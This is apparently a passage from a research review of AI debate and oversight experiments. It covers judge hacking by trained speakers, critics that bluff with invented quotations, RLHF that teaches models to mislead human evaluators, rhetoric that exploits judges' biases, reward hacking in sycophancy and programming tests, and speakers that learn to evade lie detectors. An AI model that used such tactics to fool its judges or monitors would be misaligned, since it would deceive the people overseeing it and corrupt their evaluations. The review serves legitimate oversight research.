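Several design differences could explain why Kenton and colleagues found a stable judge and Wells and colleagues didn't. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, so they shortened its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Some of the later gains may therefore come from the model making better use of its shortened reasoning, which it could learn even from a poor judge. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the speaker's parameters.

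The word limit on critiques seems at least as important as the difficulty of the problems. Critics in Wells and colleagues' experiment could write several times more than 100 words, and they behaved much like the unrestricted critics in Kenton and colleagues' early runs. Nobody has yet varied both the word limit and the difficulty in the same experiment, which would show how much each contributes.

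### When a judge can use a critic's help

A critic can protect a judge only if it has information the judge lacks and the judge uses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without any training. It paired stronger speakers with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles, and compared debate with open consultancy. The critic could agree with the solution, so its role was closer to a second reviewer than an opponent.

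They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also read samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Speakers and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Verdicts with checking, consultancy | Verdicts with checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
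| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the three judges that kept checking, mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions they accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The other two judges checked less often when a critic was present and tended to summarise the arguments instead. The first gain in the table shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, so the size of the benefit depends partly on the instructions.

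In the three successful pairings, the critic was also clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. It does suggest an easy test before training, which is to measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic writes.

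Passing the test once may not be enough, because training can change both results. As training went on, Kenton and colleagues' critic became less likely to confirm correct solutions, and their unaided judge wrote less and less.

### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used selection to imitate the effects of training. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge estimated the probability that each solution was right after reading each critique. The group could then simulate a stronger critic by favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's estimate, and a stronger solver by favouring the solutions whose estimates stayed highest after criticism.

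Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. It lowered accuracy on the programming questions, even though the selected solutions won more often. Adding a critic reduced this judge hacking on both the programming questions and the proofs.

Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy. This could happen if right solutions already score higher than wrong ones after any reasonable critique. Suppose a right solution scores 0.7 and a wrong one 0.4 after an average critique, but 0.5 and 0.2 after the strongest critique. Both scores fall, but the solver would choose the same solution either way. The sample was also too small to detect modest gains.

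In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found instead that critics that didn't train alongside the solver gave results no better than the judge alone. The two findings may be compatible. Selection works on one question at a time, so it can't produce a solver with a habit that fools the judge on thousands of questions. A fixed critic may be enough to counter ordinary mistakes but not a trick that the solver develops during training. Arcadia Alignment notes that its method can't capture such general tricks.

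The researchers also checked whether debate helps simply because the models produce more text, by letting the solver write as much extra reasoning as a debate would have used. Debate still did better on the programming questions and puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on the proofs.

### Whether more rounds help

A rebuttal lets the solver answer false criticism, which might protect correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weakened version of their judge, which had no private reasoning, fewer than 50 words for its verdict, and hardly any ability to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver hacked the judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this, and adding a rebuttal after the critic slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the standard judge and a critic.

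The arguments were poor. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with capital letters and accusations. But the rebuttal seemed to turn the judge's attention back to the mathematics, and the solver's first answers improved. The rebuttal did not help with the standard judge, which had remained reliable with a critic alone.

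In the selection experiments, rebuttals improved accuracy on the programming questions and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement and that rebuttals changed almost nothing. However, their speakers had not been trained to mislead the judge, so there were fewer tricks for rebuttals to expose.

### Speakers that start out dishonest

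Debate training might also have to correct a speaker that already has bad habits. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of this by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. The solver obeyed at first, but the reward for convincing the judge soon outweighed the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as it did without the instruction. Apparently, it could win more easily by solving a problem correctly than by defending a wrong answer.

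The critic was also told to mislead the weakened judge. Training didn't stop it from inventing errors that the judge believed. The solver's accuracy still improved, which again suggests that a dishonest critic doesn't necessarily make the solver less accurate.

Habits from earlier training can be harder to remove. Brown, Kirch and colleagues first trained a critic to accept false statements about health but reject them on other topics. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts, using judges that caught its mistakes on health questions with probability c. Rejecting a false health statement always earned 1, and accepting one earned 1 − c on average. With c = 0.3, the critic still did best by rejecting false health statements, but switching from accepting to rejecting them gained it only 0.3 on average, compared with 1 if the judges had caught every mistake.

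Recovery was slower with weaker judges. Even with a perfect judge, the critic took more than 6,000 training steps to go from catching about 8% of false health statements to catching 74%, and the share was still rising at the end. The weaker judges also gave noisier rewards, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of the smaller penalty.

In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained both debaters, starting from a model that gave wrong answers on every topic. They instructed the debaters to keep giving wrong answers to health questions. Debate training restored accuracy on other topics, but accuracy on health questions lagged behind, and longer debates lengthened the delay.

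The debaters agreed less often about health than about other subjects, which is evidence against the researchers' suspicion that they were colluding. The judges also tended to penalise the debaters' attempts to answer badly. The main problem was that improvement on other topics no longer carried over to health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. When health made up half, performance on health and other topics improved at the same rate. When the debaters were not told to answer badly, improvement carried over almost perfectly.

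This weakens the case for relying on debate to correct a speaker's behaviour in general. A bad habit may survive on a rare topic because the topic doesn't come up often enough in training, even if the judge would recognise the habit.

### A protocol that the models failed to learn

The prover-estimator protocol is supposed to reward honesty even when nobody can locate the flaw in a long argument. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to follow it, using reading-comprehension questions about long passages. A more capable model checked the last subclaim in place of a human judge.

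The experimenters trained the estimator directly on the checker's labels, using the squared difference between its probabilities and the truth. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration. Neither improved reliably. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly below zero, and its behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters had similar problems.

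In a sample debate, the prover offered subclaims that had little to do with the answer, and the estimator gave them probabilities close to 0.5. The prover barely changed during training, which suggests that it failed to learn rather than that it learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The paper's abstract, however, describes agents that either exploit those weaknesses or settle into uninformative play.

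Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can teach, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. The limitations they list make this explanation hard to establish, because the models were small, the debates were short, and nothing rewarded the prover for making its subclaims relevant. The eight-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 iterations. The experiment shows that the protocol's guarantees don't make it easy to learn, but leaves open whether capable models could use it to expose a hidden flaw.

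### The judge's ability or its distance from the speaker

If debate needs a competent judge, developers must know what makes a judge competent enough. The judge's own ability might matter most, or the gap between its ability and the speaker's might. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, they lowered its ability and widened the gap at the same time, so their result doesn't show which matters more.

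*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tries to separate the two, using school math problems and no critics. Speakers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters trained against eight frozen judges, in 12 combinations. The paper measures a judge's ability as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses. The table shows five of the seven judges the smaller speaker faced.

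| Judge | Initial ability | Wrong solutions accepted at first | Wrong solutions accepted after 100 to 150 steps | Speaker's accuracy, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33%, 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 33%, 30% |
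| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 33%, 21% |

Within each family of models, the speaker fooled the larger judge less often, but size did not reliably predict how often judges from different families were fooled, as the last three rows show. The wrong answers that fooled the judge were mostly ordinary solutions with a mistake in them. In one, every step was correct until the last, where the speaker added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

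Across the 12 combinations, better judges tended to be fooled less. The rank correlation between the judge's initial ability and the final depth of hacking was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. For the gap, it was −0.30, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.34. The judge's own ability therefore seems the better explanation, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so the data don't clearly separate the two explanations.

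The evidence on how quickly speakers fooled their judges is similar. Wang chose in advance two pairs of speaker-judge combinations for which the gap and ability hypotheses made different predictions. In one pair, the smaller speaker faced the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and the larger speaker faced the seven-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge had the greater lead over its speaker, so if the gap were decisive, it should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, it was fooled 3.5 times sooner. The result in the other pair also favored the ability hypothesis. Over all 12 combinations, however, neither ability nor the gap clearly correlated with speed.

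Only one of these judges was smaller than the speaker it supervised, and it solved the problems about as well as that speaker. The experiment therefore barely tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the speaker becomes more capable than its judge. The judges also answered with a single word and no reasoning.

The speakers' flat accuracy also has more than one possible cause. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger speaker improved by 5.4 percentage points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The run may have been too short for the smaller speaker to learn much mathematics from any reward.

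If the judge's ability matters most, developers should use their best trusted model as the judge instead of a cheaper, older one. That would slow hacking, but they would still need a critic, because even the best judge in the experiment came to accept about half of the wrong solutions.

### A test on tasks without an answer key

All these experiments used tasks with known answers, which made hacking visible but may also have made it easier to resist. A judge that can solve two thirds of the problems itself can often catch a bad argument by doing the calculation. Someone assessing a research plan can't check arguments this way, and a critic can always find something to object to.

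Kenton and colleagues suggest training on such tasks with small models and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This is practical, but the stronger judge may share the weaker one's errors, and their agreement on a bad argument would then look like success. Wang found that some wrong solutions that had fooled the better Qwen judges also fooled a Llama model not used in the training.

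A more decisive test would use a task that has a correct answer but takes a lot of work to check. For example, the speaker could read the long record of an AI agent's work and report whether the agent did what its user asked. The experimenters would plant faults in some of the records, such as a test that the agent skipped but reported as passed. They would hide the list of faults from the speaker and the judge, and have experts spend hours checking a random sample of the other reports.

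The experimenters would train speakers with the judge alone, with a fixed critic, and with a critic that trains alongside them. Training updates need to be equally large in all three conditions, so that slower learning isn't mistaken for resistance to hacking. The experimenters should also choose the critic's word limit without looking at the planted faults, because a developer who lacks the correct answers couldn't tune the limit that way. The developer could still see how often the critic wins, and a critic that wins nearly every debate is a warning sign.

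The test should focus on whether quality lasts. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of two percentage points, like the one between the peaks in the mathematics experiment, would take roughly 7,500 checked reports for each method, while detecting a fall of 20 points would take about 100. Each method would need several training runs that continue long after the judge's approval levels off.

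If the reports stayed accurate with a trained critic but became less accurate with the judge alone, debate would have protected the judge on the kind of task debate was designed for. If they became less accurate in both cases while a stronger AI judge still approved them, the speakers would have found weaknesses that AI judges share, and a better AI judge would be the wrong way to measure success. If a fixed critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could avoid most of the trouble of training a critic that learns to exploit the judge.

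## Can human judges be misled in the same way, and do juries help?

If AI judges share weaknesses, developers could ask people to judge instead. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that people were more accurate than AI judges under every protocol in the 2024 debates about hidden stories. But a speaker usually trains against a model of people, and the tricks it learns may still work on real people, whether or not an opponent is there to expose them.

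### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human judges can be misled in the same way, using two tasks. In one, a speaker with seven billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a speaker of the same size wrote programs.

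For the passage questions, the researchers trained one speaker with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and another with a reward model trained on general chatbot ratings. For the programs, they first watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the speaker for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

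Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They could consult the passage or run the program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated verdicts on passage questions | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
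| General chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved the trained speakers' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The judges didn't put in less effort, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained speaker's work and wrote slightly more tests.

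The speakers also invented evidence before training, but after training their inventions were more plausible and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Their programs became harder to read. One program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full test set. The untrained speaker's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

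Wen and colleagues also trained speakers on true correctness. These speakers became more accurate, and people fell for their remaining mistakes far less often. This supports the view that the reward causes the problem.

### The dispute over the missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs caused much of the effect. A longer version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explains that the reward models for the passage questions never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The speaker saw only the beginning of the passage, which in nearly nine cases out of ten didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It learned to be convincing because it could rarely learn to answer correctly.

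The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole passage, used a newer speaker model, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passage again and kept the other changes, the speaker did little better than guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original decline therefore also depended on the older model or its instructions.

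Carroll had worked on the 2024 experiment with simulated users. The critics accept that rewarding approval can encourage deception, but they doubt that ordinary training on paid raters' judgements encourages it to this extent.

Wen and colleagues reply that they never instructed the speaker to deceive, showed it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They say they deliberately used flawed reward models to represent evaluators who have no time to check a long source, and add that many developers also have to shorten texts to save computing power. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the 2024 debates couldn't read the stories either, but had a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper mentions neither restriction. One reader of the critique notes that the original paper presented its training as standard practice, in contrast to experiments with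 rewards designed to be hacked.

The critics have the stronger case about ordinary training, since a developer who wanted correct answers would let the speaker read the source. But the critics didn't repeat the study with people, and the original results still show that arguments learned from a listener that couldn't check them also worked on people who had little time to check. The evaluators had the passage and still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and most people could read only about a fifth of that in three minutes.

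The criticism applies less strongly to the programming result. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

### Where judges go wrong in a debate

The evaluators in that experiment heard only one side. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) examined the mistakes judges make when they hear both sides. Nineteen people, most of them from a university debating team, took turns as speakers and judges. As in the 2024 debates, only the speakers could read the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

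The researchers then looked for the causes of each wrong verdict, which could have more than one.

| Cause of the mistake | Share of mistaken consultancies | Share of mistaken debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | Not applicable |
| The honest speaker failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| The judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest speaker | 20% | 38% |
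| The dishonest speaker appealed to a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

An opponent can bring out evidence that a lone consultant would hide. But the opponent has to find the evidence, and the judge has to wait for the reply and notice the evidence in it. More skilled speakers would find the evidence, but the judge could still decide before the reply or overlook what it reveals.

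Rhetoric seems to have mattered little, but judges got only about 24 debates wrong, so 8% is two debates. Many of the judges were experienced debaters who had seen such techniques before. Nearly all the judges started out undecided, so the experiment doesn't show how debate affects people who already hold a view.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested rhetoric directly, using four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, before a judge who hadn't read the story. Both models had the same evidence and were told not to invent any. Each model described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal.

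The experimenters then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

- anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first
- verbosity bias, the tendency to mistake length for quality
- fallacy oversight, the failure to notice faulty reasoning
- pro-jargon bias, the tendency to trust technical-sounding language

The experimenters rewrote each side of each story twice for every bias. With one unaltered debate for each of the four stories, this gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The rewriting favoured the true side as often as the false one, so they could separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right.

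Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used the rhetoric (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used the rhetoric and 50% of the time when the opponent did. The 8.6 points are about half of this gap.

The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, because only about a fifth of the participants saw each technique. The experiment therefore shows that the techniques work as a group, but not which ones work individually.

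Six AI judges read each rewritten debate, and the experimenters kept it only if at least one judge moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away. They regenerated any debate that failed until it passed. This resembles a crude form of training against modeled listeners, and the selected rhetoric also swayed people. But the experiment had no comparison group of unselected debates, so it is unknown how much the selection contributed to that effect.

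The opponent also had no chance to respond to the rhetoric, because the experimenters rewrote one side's speeches and left the other's unchanged. The result therefore doesn't test debate's main protection, an opponent rewarded for exposing tricks such as fallacies and padding.

The judges also found the cases hard. They were right only about 52% of the time on average, and people who can hardly tell which side is right may be especially easy to sway with style. Their accuracy was 63% when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They may have favored the first speaker, but each story always had the same speaking order, so the gap could also come from differences between the stories.

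After giving their verdicts, 30% of participants correctly named the side with the rhetoric. This group had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Recognising rhetoric may protect people from it, but people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased.

### Debates that correct mistaken beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each. For example, someone who falsely believes supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

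Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others had a consultancy instead. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

The study's 507 human judgments are spread over five experiments. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. This group started below chance, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group, and 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing.

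Another experiment makes it more likely that the benefit is real. Participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, although this rise wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

The effect on AI judges varied from model to model.

| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
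|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Most of these models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, so it had more chances to mislead them than to correct them. All except Gemma were still more accurate after the debate than the human judges were. The paper's title is too sweeping, because one AI judge clearly improved and others were already accurate.

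To study mistaken AI judges, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy when told to hold false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. But the models had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been playing its part, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could recognise the better argument.

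### How debate can help people and still reward rhetoric

In the two studies with people, Carro and colleagues compared the same participants before and after a debate, while Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues compared debates with and without rhetoric on one side. A debate can give people useful information and make them more accurate on average, even if a speaker can win more often by adding rhetoric.

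Whether training favors honesty depends on whether truth helps a speaker more than rhetoric does. If people side with the truth 63% of the time after a plain debate, a liar wins 37% of the time. Rhetoric that adds 8.6 points raises the liar's share to 45.6%, so honesty remains the better strategy. But if people side with the truth only 57.6% of the time, the same rhetoric raises the liar's share from 42.4% to 51.0%, and the liar wins more often than an honest speaker who argues plainly.

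These figures come from different questions and different judges, so the calculation only illustrates how small the margin could be. If the honest speaker also used rhetoric, the effects might cancel out, but none of the 68 debates had rhetoric on both sides.

Neither study trained its speakers on people's verdicts, so both may underestimate what a speaker trained that way could do. They also leave out strongly held beliefs. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, where people are not very attached to their first answer. Participants who started out less confident seemed to benefit more from debate, by about four percentage points, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

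### When several judges are better than one

Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument toward the judge's blind spots.

Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of claims. If the errors are random, a liar whose case depends on one false claim wins 10% of the time. But if the judge is always wrong about claims involving very small probabilities, and these are 10% of all claims, the liar can build its case around one of them and win almost every time. The judge will accept the false claim even if an honest opponent correctly identifies it. As Carro and colleagues report, Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata have since argued that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win.

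Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. The Marquis de Condorcet published the underlying mathematics in his 1785 theory of majority decisions. *When Consensus Acquits* describes the standard version, which assumes that jurors' errors are independent given the truth, so one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Take three jurors who are each wrong 30% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

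3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

If the three jurors' errors are independent, the jury is therefore wrong 21.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is wrong 30% of the time, just like a single juror.

Shared biases can also make a jury worse than one juror. Suppose that 20% of questions trigger a bias all jurors share. Each juror is wrong 70% of the time on these questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Apart from the shared bias, their errors are independent.

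| Number of jurors | Errors on ordinary questions | Errors on questions that trigger the bias | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 78.4% | 24.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 92.2% | 19.4% |

A speaker that has learned to steer every debate toward the jurors' shared bias will succeed 92% of the time against the largest of these juries, compared with 70% against a single juror. Adding jurors removes errors that the speaker couldn't have exploited reliably, but it makes the predictable errors more consistent. A developer who tests the juries on a typical mix of questions will still conclude that larger ones are better, because the overall error rate falls from 30% to 19%.

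### Testing panels of models and people

AI judges seem to share many of their errors. *SLMJury* (2026) had small language models judge whether answers were correct, and formed every possible three-judge panel from five of them. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Three judges that were each right 89% of the time would reach about 97% together if their errors were independent.

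A panel can also be vulnerable to one bad member. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that under the usual way of pooling scores, a single corrupted judge can distort the result without limit. A fixed scale restricts the damage, but if a panel averages three scores between 0 and 1, one judge can still move the average by up to a third. A speaker would then need to find only one judge's weakness, whereas under a majority vote it would have to win over at least two of the three.

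Carro and colleagues tested panels of people by combining the answers from their debate experiments. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. When they gave more weight to confident participants, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest post-debate accuracy for people under any of the methods.

Most of this gain comes from the debate rather than the vote. Individuals in the same experiments were right about 47% of the time before the debate and 61% after, so the simple vote added only a point or two to their final accuracy. Before the debate, when individuals were wrong slightly more often than right, voting made the result worse, as the theory predicts. However, the percentages appear to come from only 72 groups, which is too few to measure such small differences well.

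Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. When people instead discussed the question with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could also be due to chance.

Discussion can make AI panels less accurate. Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold true beliefs and others false ones, and judges with true beliefs were the majority on half of the panels. A vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would therefore be right about 50% of the time if the debate changed no minds, and it was right 53.8% of the time. When the copies had to agree on an answer, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even on panels that started with a correct majority, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

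In panels of seven copies of the same model that didn't have to agree, minority judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. With seven judges drawn from different models, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

This fits the argument for varied juries, but the judges on the varied panels also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not come from using different models. The researchers also did not test voting on varied panels, which would have tested the theory more directly. Adding more judges of the same kind made no clear difference.

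Weighting votes by confidence carries another risk in training. The weighting works when confident people are more often right. They were in this study, where people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. But a speaker rewarded for a weighted verdict could gain by making people more certain as well as by changing their minds. In the passage task, Wen and colleagues found that people more often accepted wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained. If a speaker had this effect on a jury, the most confident jurors could be the ones it had misled most successfully.

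## What detectors, filters and more resistant listeners achieve

Developers who keep a listener's reaction as the reward can still limit how far training changes the speaker, flag its lies, reduce the reward for suspicious messages, or make the listener harder to fool. Most of these safeguards have helped in at least one experiment, but many rely on another model, which the speaker may also learn to exploit.

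### Limiting drift and knowing when to stop

The most common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, makes the training score

reward − β × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply is now than at the start, then average over the replies the speaker now writes. β sets the strength of the penalty.

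At the best possible trade-off, the speaker's odds of choosing one reply over another are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in reward. Suppose the starting model lies 1% of the time and a lie earns one point more than the truth. The trained speaker then lies about 7% of the time if β is 0.5, 60% if β is 0.2, and over 99% if β is 0.1. If the starting model lied 20% of the time, the trained speaker would lie about 65% of the time even with a β of 0.5. The penalty therefore keeps lying rare only if the starting model is fairly honest and β is large compared with the gain from lying.

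The penalty also limits improvements. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how often a Llama model gave in to users who disagreed with its correct answers. The rate was 34.1% before reinforcement learning and 67.6% after. Adding a drift penalty lowered the rate to 53.8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 79.2 to 70.1.

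Developers could instead stop training before hacking takes over, if they knew when that would happen. Beigi and colleagues tracked both the reward and the true quality of the answers in three tasks. In one, the reward model scored long answers higher, and quality peaked early and then declined. In the sycophancy task, reward and quality rose together for a long time before diverging. In a programming task, quality collapsed soon after the speaker discovered how to exploit the tests. The reward kept rising in all three tasks, so developers could not have used it to decide when to stop.

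Experts could check a sample of answers during training, but this is expensive. To detect a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% by the usual statistical standards, they would need to check about 1,250 answers at each of two points in training.

### Predicting when hacking will appear

A developer also can't simply reuse the stopping point from an earlier run. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that hacking began at quite different times when they repeated the same training with different random choices. A model that hacked more often at the start didn't necessarily reach widespread hacking sooner.

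They therefore built a simulator to predict when hacking starts, which they define as the first training step where at least half of the speaker's attempts are hacks. For each programming problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws simulated attempts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using patterns from real training runs, including how hacking on one problem spreads to others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of likely start times.

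Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for eight new training plans with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset time had an error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of each plan to predict that plan's other runs gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much repeated runs vary.

The simulator also helped them choose the order of the training problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with four orders chosen this way than with four standard ones. Hacking tended to begin earlier when training started with easy problems or used more attempts per problem.

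But the simulator can learn only from runs in which somebody has already labelled the hacks. Deng and colleagues studied two known loopholes in programming tests, and software could detect both. A developer who rewards a speaker for a listener's reaction usually has no such labels, because misleading arguments are harder to recognise. For these rewards, the experiment mainly shows the risk of relying on the stopping point of a single earlier run.

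### When lie detectors produce honesty

A lie detector might supply some of the missing labels. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used one to flag answers for careful review. Their dataset contains about 65,000 questions to workplace chatbots, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts the information the chatbot has. Their detector uses a model's internal activity as it processes an answer. They trained it on 5% of the examples, which they assumed expensive reviewers had labeled correctly.

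The experimenters then simulated low-cost reviewers who prefer lies unless the detector raises an alarm. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. They used these values to generate preferences between pairs of answers, then trained speakers on the preferences with either GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, or direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the speaker learns from the existing pairs without generating its own answers.

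| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

If the speaker couldn't predict which lies the detector would catch, its average reward for lying would be 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p, where p is the share of lies caught. Lying would earn more than telling the truth only if the detector caught less than a third of lies. But the speakers trained with GRPO lied most of the time when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, because they had learned to use the kinds it missed.

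Cundy and Gleave identify three factors that favour honesty: a more accurate detector, less exploration during training, and a stronger penalty for drifting from an honest starting model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

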